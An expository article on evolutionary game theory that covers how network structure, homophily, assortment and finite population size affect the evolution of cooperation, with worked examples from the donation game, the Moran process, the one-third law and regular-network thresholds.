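# Network topology, homophily and population size in the evolution of cooperation

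## The games, the networks and the meaning of homophily

Evolutionary game theory is the study of how behaviours spread through a population when the behaviours with the highest payoffs are imitated most or leave the most offspring. The players can be bacteria, animals or people, and they don't have to reason about the game, because a strategy is just something a player does. Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, date the field's real start to two books, John Maynard Smith's *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (1982) and Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984).

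Much of the field concerns cooperation, which here means giving up some of one's own payoff so that somebody else benefits. Vampire bats feed their roost mates, and people pay into social security. Yet there is an argument that helpers ought to die out, because only they make the sacrifice while everybody enjoys the help. This argument assumes that the population is very large and that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Real players mostly deal with a few neighbours, tend to meet others like themselves, and often live in populations small enough for luck to matter.

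### Two games

In the donation game, a cooperator pays a cost c to give a partner a benefit b, with b greater than c. A defector pays nothing and gives nothing. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* (Iyer and Killingback, 2016) illustrates the game with two people who each produce a blood factor the other lacks and can choose whether to donate it. The payoffs to the row player are below, with the values for b = 3 and c = 1 in brackets.

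| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | b − c (2) | −c (−1) |
| Defect | b (3) | 0 (0) |

Defecting earns 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −1 against a defector. A player therefore earns c more by defecting, whatever the other player does, although two cooperators do better (2 each) than two defectors (0 each).

Now let a fraction x of a very large population cooperate, and let the population be well mixed, so that every player is equally likely to meet every other. Cooperators and defectors both meet a cooperator with probability x. The cooperator earns bx − c on average and the defector earns bx, so the gap is c again, whatever x is. The replicator equation, the standard description of a large population in which a strategy grows when it earns more than the average, turns this gap into a rate of change:

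dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(bx − c) − bx] = −c x(1 − x)

The right-hand side is negative for every x between 0 and 1, so any mixed population moves towards all-defection. With c = 1, the share of cooperators falls from 99% to 50% after about 4.6 units of time and to 1% after about 9.2. Over that time the average payoff, (b − c)x, falls from 1.98 to 0.02. The benefit b does not appear in the equation because defectors receive help just as often as cooperators do, so even a benefit of 300 would not slow the decline. Population structure can therefore sustain cooperation in this game only if it changes who receives the help or whom the helpers compete with.

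The public goods game extends the dilemma to groups. Each cooperator in a group of n pays c into a pot, the pot grows by a multiplication factor r, and all n members share it equally. If j members contribute, the payoffs are

defector: rcj/n

cooperator: rcj/n − c

*Freedom to choose between public resources promotes cooperation* makes the usual assumption that r is smaller than n. For example, if n = 5, r = 3 and c = 1, each contribution returns 0.6 to every member, including the contributor.

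| Contributors among the other four | Payoff if you contribute | Payoff if you defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

With the same companions, a defector always earns 0.4 more than a contributor, which is c(1 − r/n). If r were greater than 5, a contributor would get back more than it put in, and there would be no dilemma. In effect, a contributor gives 0.6 to each of four companions, 2.4 in total, and ends up 0.4 worse off. When a large population forms its groups at random, contributors and defectors have on average the same number of contributors among their companions, 4x. The gap of 0.4 therefore holds at every x, and defection takes over here too, even though a group of five contributors would earn 2 each and a group of five defectors nothing.

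### Networks

A network is a set of players and the links between them. Players interact only with their neighbours, the players they are linked to. A player's degree, k, is their number of neighbours. Clustering is the share of pairs of a player's neighbours who are also linked to each other, averaged over all players. For example, a player with four neighbours has six pairs of neighbours, and if two of those pairs are linked, the clustering around that player is 1/3.

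| Network | How to build it | Degree | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Link every player to every other | N − 1 for all N players | 1 |
| Square lattice | Put players on a grid and link each to the nearest 4 or 8 | 4 or 8 | 0 with four neighbours, 3/7 with eight |
| Random regular | Draw links at random but give everyone the same number | k for all | Near 0 if large |
| Random | Link randomly drawn pairs | Varies around an average | Near 0 if large |
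| Small-world | Start from a ring or lattice and move a few links to random places | Close to the original | Can stay high |
| Scale-free | Add players one by one, favouring links to those who already have many | Low for most, very high for a few hubs | Near 0 in the standard recipe |
| Star | Link one hub to everyone else | N − 1 for the hub, 1 for the rest | 0 |

A small-world network can be built from a ring in which each player is linked to the two nearest players on either side. The ring has a clustering of 1/2, but crossing it takes many steps. According to Szabó and Fáth, moving about one link in a hundred to a random place is enough to bring the average distance down to roughly that of a random network, while the clustering hardly changes. On a square lattice of 10,000 players the average distance is of the order of 100 steps, compared with between 6 and 7 on a random network of the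 same size with average degree 4.

On a network, a cooperator helps every neighbour. With k neighbours, i of them cooperators, a cooperator earns bi − ck in total and a defector earns bi. Some models use the average payoff per neighbour instead, which doesn't change the ranking when everyone has the same degree but matters a good deal when some players are hubs. A defector earns more than a cooperator with the same number of cooperating neighbours, but a cooperator can earn more if it has more of them. With b = 3, c = 1 and k = 4, a cooperator with four cooperating neighbours earns 8, while a defector with one earns 3.

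A complete network represents a well-mixed population. Szabó and Fáth point out that a population also behaves as if well-mixed when each player has only a few partners but draws new ones at random every round. Having few partners therefore changes the outcome only if the partnerships last.

### Update rules and selection strength

An update rule specifies how one player's strategy replaces another's. Common update rules are short procedures that a computer repeats, usually until only one strategy is left.

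- Death-birth: pick a player uniformly at random and empty that player's place. The neighbours compete for it, each with a chance proportional to fitness, and the place takes the winner's strategy.
- Birth-death: pick a player from the whole population with a chance proportional to fitness. Then pick one of that player's neighbours uniformly at random, and give the neighbour the first player's strategy.
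- Pairwise comparison: pick a player at random and one neighbour at random. The player adopts the neighbour's strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp(−δΔ)), where Δ is the neighbour's payoff minus the player's own.

Fitness here means 1 + δ × payoff, where δ is the selection strength. Some authors write w or β instead of δ, and some use exp(δ × payoff), which is never negative and is approximately equal to 1 + δ × payoff when δ is small. At δ = 0, payoffs have no effect and strategy frequencies change only by chance.

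Suppose that under death-birth two cooperators who earn 2 each and two defectors who earn 3 each compete for an empty place. A cooperator wins with probability 1.02/2.05, or 49.8%, at δ = 0.01 and 3/7, or 43%, at δ = 1. In pairwise comparison, a player who compares payoffs with a neighbour earning 1 more copies that neighbour with probability 50.2% at δ = 0.01 and 73% at δ = 1. Imitation is noisy by design, so a player sometimes copies a neighbour who earns less.

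Most of the exact theory assumes weak selection, with δ close to zero, partly because this makes the mathematics tractable. Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026), in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, describe the method as a small perturbation of pure drift and note that the computation needed for an analytical solution at general selection strengths grows exponentially. The biological reason is that a single game is usually one of many influences on fitness. Neither reason justifies the assumption when the game largely determines the players' fitness.

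Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, found that the death-birth and birth-death update rules give almost the same dynamics in an unstructured population but very different outcomes on networks. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, explained the difference for networks in which every player's links have the same total weight. Under weak selection, cooperation can win on these networks only if payoffs act in the second step of the update, where only neighbours compete, rather than in the first, where the whole population does.

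### Topology, homophily and assortment

Topology is the pattern of links. It would be exactly the same pattern if every player switched strategy overnight.

Homophily is the tendency of similar players to interact more often than they would by chance. The classic definition in sociology, by McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook (2001), is that contact occurs at a higher rate between similar people than between dissimilar people. This describes a rate but not its cause. Evolutionary models usually treat homophily as a cause, a bias in who meets whom, which is the more useful sense for studying what makes cooperation spread. Chen, Chen and Fu (2026) use the word this way in *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex interaction networks*.

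Observers measure assortment after partnerships form. The assortment index s is the probability that a cooperator's partner cooperates minus the probability that a defector's partner does. In a very large well-mixed population, s is 0.

Alan Grafen's 1979 model is the simplest way to connect the last two. With probability h a player meets someone of the same strategy, and otherwise a random member of the population. If half the population cooperates and h = 0.2, a cooperator's partner cooperates with probability 0.6 and a defector's with probability 0.4. In this model s equals h at every mix of strategies, and cooperators earn more than defectors when sb exceeds c. *Assortment and the evolution of cooperation in a Moran process* (Cooney, Allen and Veller, 2015) gives two possible origins for h. Players may prefer similar partners, or relatives may stay near each other and so meet often. The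 payoffs for a given h are the same in both cases.

Homophily can also exist without any assortment of strategies. In the model of Chen and colleagues, players interact only with those who share a trait, such as blood type or hair colour, but copy strategies from the whole population. Offspring inherit both trait and strategy, so the two become correlated and cooperators often meet cooperators. If the trait never mutates, however, the condition for cooperation is the same as without homophily, because one trait eventually takes over the population and everyone can then interact with everyone else.

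The reverse case, assortment with no preference for similar partners, needs only six players on a ring, each with two neighbours. Start with the strategies alternating:

C D C D C D

Every cooperator's partners defect and every defector's partners cooperate, so s = −1. Now let the second player copy a neighbour. Both neighbours cooperate, so the result is C C C D C D. Then let the fifth player copy a neighbour. Both neighbours defect, and the ring becomes

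C C C D D D

The last player is next to the first, so four of the cooperators' six partner slots now hold cooperators, as do two of the defectors' six. This gives s = 4/6 − 2/6 = 1/3. No player chose a partner and no link moved. Payoffs did not affect the copying, because each copier had only one strategy to copy. With b = 3 and c = 1, the cooperators earn 1, 4 and 1 and the defectors earn 3, 0 and 3, so both groups average 2. In the alternating ring, every cooperator earned −2 and every defector earned 6.

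Other sequences of copying on the ring would have given other values of s, but the effect is general. For large networks in which everyone has degree k, Ohtsuki and colleagues calculated that copying between neighbours under weak selection soon brings s to about 1/(k − 1). With k = 4 and half the population cooperating, a cooperator's neighbour cooperates with probability 2/3 and a defector's with probability 1/3. With k = 10, the two probabilities differ by only 1/9. The derivation assumes a network without short loops, so it is an approximation for lattices. On a network, s alone does not determine whether cooperation spreads, because neighbours who help each other may also compete for the same places.

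Topology therefore affects cooperation largely through the assortment that develops when players copy their neighbours. *A minimal model for the emergence of cooperation in randomly growing networks* (2016) makes this point about the lattice simulations that Martin Nowak and Robert May published in 1992, in which every player had the same number of neighbours and cooperators survived by grouping together. Assortment also depends on the game. In *Evolution of Cooperation on Spatially Embedded Networks* (2012), strategies started in random positions on several networks, and in the hawk-dove game, where the best reply is to do the opposite of one's partner, cooperators tended to end up next to defectors.

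Measured assortment is weak evidence of homophily, because it may come from copying and because the measure itself can mislead. *On the inadequacy of nominal assortativity for assessing homophily in networks* (2022) examines nominal assortativity, the single number that network scientists commonly use to measure mixing between groups. Networks with identical mixing can get different values because their groups differ in size, and a network in which one group prefers its own members and the other prefers outsiders can score zero. Iyer and Killingback use "assortativity" in a different sense. In their simulations, they vary the tendency of players with many links to be linked to one another, which is a property of the network's topology and does not depend on whether anyone cooperates.

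## How chance decides outcomes in small populations

The replicator equation describes a population so large that the strategy with the higher payoff always becomes more common. In a population of 20, or even 2,000, a strategy that earns less can still spread because individuals happen to copy it, and one that earns more can die out while it is still rare. The important quantity in a finite population is therefore the probability that a strategy takes over. The standard model for calculating it is the Moran process, which P. A. P. Moran introduced into genetics in 1958. This section assumes a well-mixed population, so any effect comes from its size and not from a network.

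### The Moran process

Suppose i of the N players use strategy A and the other N − i use strategy B. One step of the process goes as follows.

1. One player reproduces. Each player's chance of being that player is proportional to its fitness, 1 + δ × its average payoff.
2. The offspring has its parent's strategy. It takes the place of one of the N players, each with probability 1/N.

The number of A-players, i, goes up by one if an A-player reproduces and a B-player dies, and down by one in the reverse case. Otherwise it stays the same. Without mutation, the process stops only when i reaches 0 or the population size N.

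Let f be the fitness of an A-player and g that of a B-player, with a subscript for the number of A-players at the time. A step up from i is f_i/g_i times as likely as a step down. Now let x_i be the probability that A eventually takes over when it starts with i players. These probabilities satisfy

x_(i+1) − x_i = (g_i/f_i)(x_i − x_(i−1))

so each increase is the previous one multiplied by g_i/f_i. The first increase is x_1 itself, because x_0 = 0, and all N increases must add up to 1. This gives the fixation probability of a single A-player:

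ρ_A = 1 / [1 + g_1/f_1 + (g_1 g_2)/(f_1 f_2) + … + (g_1 ⋯ g_(N−1))/(f_1 ⋯ f_(N−1))]

The formula predates its use in game theory. In *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004) applied it to games in which fitness depends on how many others use each strategy.

If payoffs have no effect, every ratio is 1, the bracket adds up to N, and ρ_A = 1/N. This is because everyone alive in the distant future will descend from just one of today's N players, and without selection each player is equally likely to be that ancestor. Wang and colleagues describe evolutionary games as an extension of the voter model, in which people adopt the opinions of randomly chosen others. The 1/N baseline also holds in that model.

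"Selection favours A" can mean that the fixation probability ρ_A is above 1/N, so a lone A-player is more likely to take over the population than it would be by chance alone. It can also mean that ρ_A is above ρ_B, so A replaces B more easily than B replaces A. A strategy can meet the second condition without the first, since both fixation probabilities can be below 1/N and one will still usually be higher. If mutations are rare, the strategy with the higher fixation probability is more common in the long run. According to *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, a 2010 review, a population with rare mutations almost always consists of a single strategy, and new mutants arrive one at a time and either die out or take over.

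### The donation game in a population of N

In a population of N, a cooperator can meet i − 1 other cooperators and a defector can meet i, because nobody plays against themselves. The cooperator's average payoff is b(i − 1)/(N − 1) − c and the defector's is bi/(N − 1). The cooperator's payoff minus the defector's is therefore

−(c + b/(N − 1))

The −c term is the same as in an infinite population. The extra term, b/(N − 1), puts cooperators at a further disadvantage, which is largest when N is small because the player a cooperator helps is then a larger share of its competition. With b = 3 and c = 1, the cooperator trails by 4 when N = 2, by 2 when N = 4, by 1.3 when N = 11 and by 1.03 when N = 101.

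With N = 4 and δ = 0.1, the ratios g/f are 1.1/0.9, 1.2/1.0 and 1.3/1.1, and the formula gives a lone cooperator an 18.4% chance of taking over, against a baseline of 25%. A lone defector among three cooperators has a 32.0% chance. Defection is favoured in both senses for every N. Cooperation can still take over by chance in a finite population, but finite size alone never raises its probability of doing so above the neutral baseline.

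By the same arithmetic, a player can gain an advantage by lowering its own payoff to harm another, which biologists call spite. Suppose a player gives up 1 unit of payoff to reduce its partner's payoff by 3. The player's payoff minus that of one who does nothing is −1 + 3/(N − 1), which is positive for N = 2 and N = 3, zero for N = 4 and negative for larger N. In general, giving up c to reduce a partner's payoff by h gives an advantage when h is greater than c(N − 1).

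*Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2004) analyzes several games in which fitness equals payoff. In one, everyone earns 3 from meeting an A-player and 1 from meeting a B-player, whatever their own strategy. In effect, A-players give others 2 and lose nothing themselves. The two strategies would do equally well in an infinite population, but in a finite one a lone A-player takes over with probability 1/(2N) and a lone B-player with probability 3/(2N), for every N. The payoff gap between the strategies shrinks as the population grows, but a takeover then requires more steps, and the two effects cancel.

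In another of their games, A earns more than B against an A-player (3.1 instead of 3) and against a B-player (1.02 instead of 1), so an infinite population would end up all A. But when N is 21 or less, selection favours B replacing A and opposes A replacing B. This is because an A-player earns 1.02 and a B-player earns 3 when they meet, and these meetings have a large effect in a small population. Selection favours A at every stage only when N is at least 102. A penalty that shrinks as N grows also appears on networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours.

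### The one-third law

For other games the outcome is less one-sided. Write AB for the payoff of an A-player against a B-player, and AA, BA and BB likewise. Let D_i be the average payoff of an A-player minus that of a B-player when there are i A-players. If δ is small, g_i/f_i is approximately 1 − δD_i. In the bracket of the fixation formula, D_1 appears in all N − 1 products, D_2 in N − 2 of them, and so on, so the bracket becomes

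N − δ[(N − 1)D_1 + (N − 2)D_2 + … + D_(N−1)]

A lone A-player therefore beats the 1/N baseline when the weighted sum in the square brackets is positive. Filling in the payoffs gives the condition of Nowak and colleagues:

(N − 2)AA + (2N − 1)AB > (N + 1)BA + (2N − 4)BB

In the donation game, the left side minus the right side is −3[(N − 1)c + b], which is negative for every N, as it should be. When N is large, the condition for any game simplifies to

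AA + 2AB > BA + 2BB

Dividing both sides by 3 gives the average payoffs of the two strategies in a population where one-third of the players use A. Under weak selection in a large population, a lone A-player is therefore more likely to take over than a neutral mutant if A would earn more than B when one-third of the players use A. This is called the one-third law.

*The one-third law of evolutionary dynamics* (Ohtsuki, Bordalo and Nowak, 2007) explains where the one-third comes from. It follows the descendants of a single neutral A mutant until they die out or take over the population, counting only the steps that change the number of A-players. On average, 2(N − i)/N such steps happen while there are i A-players. With N = 100, that is 1.98 steps at i = 1, one step at i = 50 and 0.02 at i = 99. The average falls as i rises because most lineages die out early, and only one in i ever grows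 to i players. Averaged over all these steps, one-third of the opponents a player meets are A-players and two-thirds are B-players, so a mutant's payoff against the residents counts twice as much as its payoff against other mutants.

The law is most useful for games in which each strategy is the best reply to itself, so that AA > BA and BB > AB. In an infinite population, A then spreads only if its frequency starts above an invasion barrier,

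x* = (BB − AB)/(AA − AB − BA + BB)

and a single mutant is always below it. In a finite population a lineage can drift across the barrier by chance. According to the law, selection favours this kind of takeover, in the sense of beating 1/N, when the barrier is below one-third.

### Tit-for-tat against constant defection

Nowak and colleagues' main example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player earns 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, 5 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. Over n rounds the payoffs are as follows.

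| | Against tit-for-tat | Against constant defection |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 3n | n − 1 |
| Constant defection | n + 4 | n |

Tit-for-tat loses 1 to a defector in the first round and nothing after that, while two tit-for-tat players gain from every round. Putting these payoffs into the weak-selection condition gives

n > (6N + 3)/(2N − 4)

A lone tit-for-tat player beats the baseline if the game lasts more than 10.5 rounds at N = 3, 6.75 at N = 4 and 3.9 at N = 10. This threshold approaches 3 rounds as N grows but always stays above it, so a one-shot game can never meet the condition. In a game of n rounds, the barrier is 1/(2n − 3), which falls below one-third when n exceeds 3.

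The condition gets easier to meet as N grows, but the advantage of tit-for-tat keeps rising with N only if selection weakens as the population grows. At a fixed δ, the advantage rises and then falls. The table below gives values from the full fixation formula for 10 rounds and δ = 0.1. A value of 1 is the neutral baseline.

| Population size N | Fixation probability of tit-for-tat × N |
|---|---|
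| 3 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.6 |
| 2,000 | 0.81 |
| 5,000 | 0.015 |

In very small populations, tit-for-tat does poorly because it helps a competitor in the first round, and that competitor is a large part of the population. In very large populations, it rarely becomes common enough for selection to favor it. With 10 rounds, it must exceed 1/17 of the population, which is about 6 players when N = 100 and about 294 when N = 5,000. A lineage can grow to 6 players by chance despite mild selection against it, but almost never to 294.

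Taylor and colleagues found the same pattern in a game with payoffs AA = 2.9, AB = 1.8, BA = 2.2 and BB = 2. A single A-player's chance of taking over the population exceeded the neutral baseline of 1/N only when the population size N was from 10 to 76.

The bottom row of the table also shows that a strategy can be favoured in one sense but not the other. At N = 5,000, tit-for-tat takes over far less often than a neutral mutant would, but a lone defector's chance of taking over a population of tit-for-tat players is smaller still, by hundreds of orders of magnitude. If mutations were rare enough, the population would spend nearly all its time playing tit-for-tat in the long run, though the wait might be too long to matter for any real population.

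### Evolutionary stability when N is finite

In an infinite population, strategy B is evolutionarily stable against strategy A if a small group of A-players entering a population of B-players would earn less than the residents. By this definition, constant defection is stable against tit-for-tat however long the game lasts. Nowak and colleagues argued that stability in a finite population requires both that a single A-player have lower fitness than the residents and that A's fixation probability, the chance that it takes over the whole population, be below 1/N, where N is the population size.

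With 10 rounds and weak selection, constant defection meets both conditions for stability at N = 2 and N = 3. From N = 4 it meets only the condition on fitness, because a lone tit-for-tat player still earns less than the defectors around it, but its lineage takes over more often than a neutral one would. At δ = 0.1, constant defection becomes stable again between N = 1,000 and N = 2,000, where the values in the table drop back below 1.

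When N is large and selection is weak, the two conditions for evolutionary stability become BB > AB and an invasion barrier above one-third. The traditional definition of evolutionary stability is then necessary but not sufficient, and in small populations it is neither. Nowak and colleagues give an example in which B dominates A in an infinite population, yet only A is stable for N from 2 to 17, both are stable from 18 to 21, and only B is stable from 22 upward.

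In *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models*, Molina and Earn (2021) showed that there is in general no population size beyond which one can ignore fixation and check only whether a rare mutant does worse than the residents. This contradicts a widespread belief that, for mutations with small enough effects, the invasion check is sufficient in a large enough population.

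### Where the one-third law fails

The one-third law requires selection so weak that δ is small compared with 1/N. Sample and Allen (2016), in *The limits of weak selection and large population size*, made this precise by taking the limits of small δ and large N in different orders. If δ goes to zero first and N then grows, the law holds. If N grows first, a lone A-player's chance of taking over exceeds the 1/N baseline only if A earns at least as much against B as B earns against itself (AB ≥ BB), and AA + AB ≥ BA + BB. Tit-for-tat always fails the first condition, because it earns n − 1 against a defector, while a defector earns n against another defector.

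The comparison between the two rivals holds in both orders of limits. Apart from ties, ρ_A exceeds ρ_B when AA + AB > BA + BB, a condition tit-for-tat meets when the game lasts more than 2.5 rounds. Real populations lie between the two extremes, and *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics* (2025) likewise treats the rate at which selection weakens as N grows as part of the definition of a large-population limit. Ohtsuki, Bordalo and Nowak describe how, as N × δ increases, the barrier below which a mutant has any advantage falls from one-third towards zero.

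The one-third law survives most changes to the update rule. In *Universality of weak selection*, Wu, Altrock and colleagues (2010) proved it for every pairwise comparison rule in which players sometimes copy others who earn the same and are more likely to copy those who earn slightly more. They also proved it for every Moran process in which fitness rises as soon as payoff does. To break the law, they had to construct rules that are flat where payoffs are equal, such as copying with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ³)), where Δ is the payoff difference. Small differences then have almost no effect, and the sign of the leading term no longer depends on whether the barrier is below one-third. It is unclear whether anyone follows such rules.

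*Fixation in large populations* (2014) generalises the law to games with more than two players, where payoffs need not change linearly with the number of A-players. *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* suggests that a similar rule may not hold at all if the population size fluctuates.

### How long a takeover lasts, and what strong selection changes

A strategy's fixation probability matters little if the takeover would take longer than the species survives. In *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, Antal and Scheuring calculated the average number of steps a successful takeover needs. For a neutral mutant in a population of size N, the average is N(N − 1) steps. At N = 100, that is 9,900 steps, or 99 generations if N steps count as one generation.

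When a lone A-player's strategy takes over the population, it takes as long on average as when a lone B-player's does, whatever the game. Reversing any path from one A-player to N gives a path of the same length by which a lone B-player takes over. The probabilities of the two paths differ by a factor that is the same for every path, so the averages are equal. This makes comparing ρ_A with ρ_B a more reliable guide to which strategy a population mostly plays.

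Their results for large N, with selection at a fixed strength, depend on the type of game.

| Game in an infinite population | Steps until takeover |
|---|---|
| One strategy always earns more | About N ln N |
| Each strategy is the best reply to itself | About N ln N |
| Each strategy does better when rare | Grows exponentially with N |

Tit-for-tat against constant defection is in the middle row, so when tit-for-tat does win, it wins quickly. The bottom row covers the hawk-dove game, where one of the two strategies can have a sizeable fixation probability even in a huge population. In practice the population stays mixed, so that probability is a poor guide to what anyone would observe.

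Wu, Altrock and colleagues showed that a mutant with an advantage at every frequency can take longer than a neutral one to take over a population if AA − AB − BA + BB is negative. In the donation game this sum is zero, so weak selection changes the probability of a takeover but, to a first approximation, not its duration.

Even under strong selection, chance can eliminate a mutant while it is rare. Antal and Scheuring's large-N formula puts the probability that a lone defector among cooperators takes over the population at δc/(1 + δb). With b = 3 and c = 1, that is about 1% at δ = 0.01 and 20% at δ = 0.5. Even in the second case, defection dies out four times in five, although defectors always earn more than cooperators. A lone cooperator's chance of taking over shrinks exponentially with N.

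Whether one can extend weak-selection results to stronger selection depends on the question. Under the pairwise comparison rule introduced earlier, the ratio ρ_A/ρ_B equals exp(δ × the sum of all the D_i), so raising δ can never change which of the two is larger. The sum is positive when

(N − 2)AA + N·AB > N·BA + (N − 2)BB

and the ratio (N − 2)/N in this condition is the structure coefficient of a well-mixed population. For two strategies and two-player games, the ranking is equally safe under other imitation rules.

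Wu, García and colleagues (2013) found in *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* that the ranking of strategies under weak selection can change as selection becomes stronger, if three players interact at once or there are three strategies. In about a quarter of randomly generated three-strategy games, at least one pair of strategies changed places. One of their examples is a public goods game with cooperators, defectors and punishers, who contribute and also pay to fine defectors. Punishers are the most common under weak selection, but defectors are the most common when selection is moderate. *Fixation probabilities for multi-allele Moran dynamics with weak selection* (2026) extends the formulas to three types competing at the same time. These formulas match simulations closely, but only when selection is weak.

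All of these calculations assume a well-mixed population, whose state is fully described by the number of A-players. On a network, the positions of the A-players also matter. Sample and Allen cite a proof that computing fixation probabilities on arbitrary networks, without assuming weak selection, is PSPACE-hard, so computer scientists believe the problem has no efficient general solution.

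## Networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours

In a well-mixed population, selection never favours cooperation in the donation game, whatever the population's size. The simplest networks on which this can change are the regular ones, where every player has the same degree k. Rings, square lattices and random regular networks all belong here. Nobody on them has more partners than anyone else, so any effect on cooperation must come from who lives next to whom. For these networks Ohtsuki and colleagues found that, under death-birth updating, selection favours cooperation when

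b/c > k

If this holds, a lone cooperator takes over the population with a probability above 1/N and a lone defector with a probability below 1/N.

### The ring

On a large ring, where k = 2, the rule can be derived without approximation because the descendants of a single cooperator form one unbroken block, which can grow or shrink only at its two ends.

If the defector just outside one end of the block dies, the cooperator at that end and the next defector compete for the empty place. Payoffs are calculated before the death, so they include the dead player's help. The cooperator receives help from one neighbour and helps two, so it earns b − 2c, while the defector earns 0. If the cooperator at the end dies instead, the next cooperator in has earned 2b − 2c and the defector just outside has earned b. In both cases the cooperator's payoff exceeds the defector's by b − 2c, so the block tends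 to grow when b/c > 2.

### Pair approximation

On other regular networks, the cooperators break up into fragments of many different shapes. Pair approximation ignores these shapes and tracks only the fraction x of cooperators, the probability q_C that a cooperator's neighbour cooperates, and the probability q_D that a defector's neighbour cooperates. It assumes that, given a player's strategy, the strategies of that player's neighbours are independent of each other.

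The derivation starts with δ = 0, so that payoffs have no effect. Two events change the number of links between cooperators. In one, a defector dies and a cooperating neighbour fills the place. This creates a cooperator-cooperator link with that neighbour and, on average, (k − 1)q_D more with the others. In the other event, a cooperator dies and a defecting neighbour fills the place, which destroys (k − 1)q_C such links on average. The two events are equally likely, because each needs one end of a cooperator-defector link to die and the other end to win. The average net change is therefore proportional to

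1 + (k − 1)q_D − (k − 1)q_C

It reaches zero when q_C − q_D = 1/(k − 1), the value of the assortment index s given earlier. Payoffs shift x only in proportion to δ, and chance moves it slowly in a large population, so the neighbourhoods settle before x has changed much.

Multiplying by k − 1 gives the central result of the derivation. A cooperator and a defector competing for a vacant place each have k − 1 neighbours besides that place, and among these the cooperator has on average exactly one more cooperator than the defector has, whatever the mix of strategies. With k = 4, the cooperator has on average 1.2 cooperating neighbours and the defector 0.2 when 10% of the population cooperates. These averages are 2 and 1 at 50%, and 2.8 and 1.8 at 90%.

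The payoffs follow directly. The dead player gave the same to both competitors, so its contribution cancels.

cooperator: b(k − 1)q_C − ck

defector: b(k − 1)q_D

difference: b − ck

The cooperator receives one more benefit than the defector but incurs the cost k times. With k = 4, b = 5, c = 1 and half the population cooperating, the cooperator's payoff is 10 − 4 = 6 and the defector's is 5. With b = 3, the cooperator's payoff is 2 and the defector's is 3.

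The last step turns this gap into a fixation probability. Ohtsuki and colleagues treated x as a quantity that drifts slowly under selection while chance pushes it about (a diffusion approximation). For the donation game in a large population, their result for a lone cooperator reduces to

ρ_C ≈ 1/N + (δ/2)(b − ck)

The derivation assumes weak selection and a population much larger than k, so that x stays nearly constant while the mix of strategies in each neighbourhood settles. It also assumes that the network has no triangles or other short loops, because an individual's neighbours do not have independent strategies if they are linked to each other.

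The method works for any game between two strategies. As k grows, the condition for beating 1/N approaches the one-third law. For small k, the condition can be much easier to meet. In a large well-mixed population, tit-for-tat beats 1/N against constant defection when the repeated prisoner's dilemma of the previous section lasts more than 3 rounds. With the same payoffs, the network condition for k = 4 lowers this threshold to 1.5 rounds.

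### The exact condition in a finite population

Taylor, Day and Wild, in *Evolution of cooperation in a finite homogeneous graph* (2007), removed the assumption of a large population. They used inclusive fitness, which adds up the effects of an act on everybody's reproduction and weights each effect by the person's genetic relatedness to the actor. Under death-birth updating and weak selection, cooperation is favoured when

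b/c > (N − 2)/(N/k − 2)

They proved this for networks in which any two places can be exchanged by a symmetry of the whole network. Yu-Ting Chen later proved it for every regular network. For k = 4, the threshold is 98/23, or about 4.26, when N = 100, and 18/3 = 6 when N = 20. When N = 8, the denominator is zero and no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation.

| Degree k | N = 20 | N = 100 | N = 500 |
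|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.04 | 2.01 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.26 | 4.05 |
| 6 | 13.5 | 6.68 | 6.12 |
| 8 | 36 | 9.33 | 8.23 |
| 10 | Never | 12.25 | 10.38 |

The exact threshold exceeds k by 2k(k − 1)/(N − 2k), so b/c > k is necessary but not sufficient. The excess is below 1 only when N is greater than 2k², which means more than 32 players when k = 4 and more than 200 when k = 10.

The same formula covers the well-mixed population, which is the network with k = N − 1. Without the division, the condition is b(N − 2k) > ck(N − 2). When k = N − 1, the factor multiplying b is negative, so the condition can hold only if b is also negative, meaning that the player harms its partners. The harm must exceed c(N − 1), which is the condition for spite in the previous section. In general, networks in which k is more than half of N favour spite over help.

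### Why the update rule matters

Under birth-death updating, selection never favours cooperation, even though the network, the game and the assortment are the same. A strategy spreads when a player reproduces and its offspring replaces a neighbour, so cooperation spreads only if cooperators next to defectors reproduce more often than those defectors do.

The cooperator still has one more cooperator among its k − 1 other neighbours than the defector has among its own. But the defector also has the cooperator as a neighbour, so both have the same number of cooperating neighbours. The benefits cancel, and the cooperator earns ck less than the defector, whatever the value of b. With k = 4, b = 5, c = 1 and half the population cooperating, the cooperator has two cooperating neighbours and earns 10 − 4 = 6. The defector has one cooperator among its other three neighbours, plus the cooperator beside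 it, and earns 10.

In the exact calculation of Taylor, Day and Wild, b even counts against the cooperator. The net effect of helping under birth-death is proportional to

−b − c(N − 1)

This is the cooperator's disadvantage in a well-mixed population of the same size, multiplied by N − 1. It does not depend on the network, and it stays the same if individuals play the game with one set of partners and send their offspring to another.

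Under pairwise comparison, two neighbours also compete directly, so the same calculation gives −ck and rules out cooperation. Many simulations use pairwise comparison, so this result matters when interpreting them.

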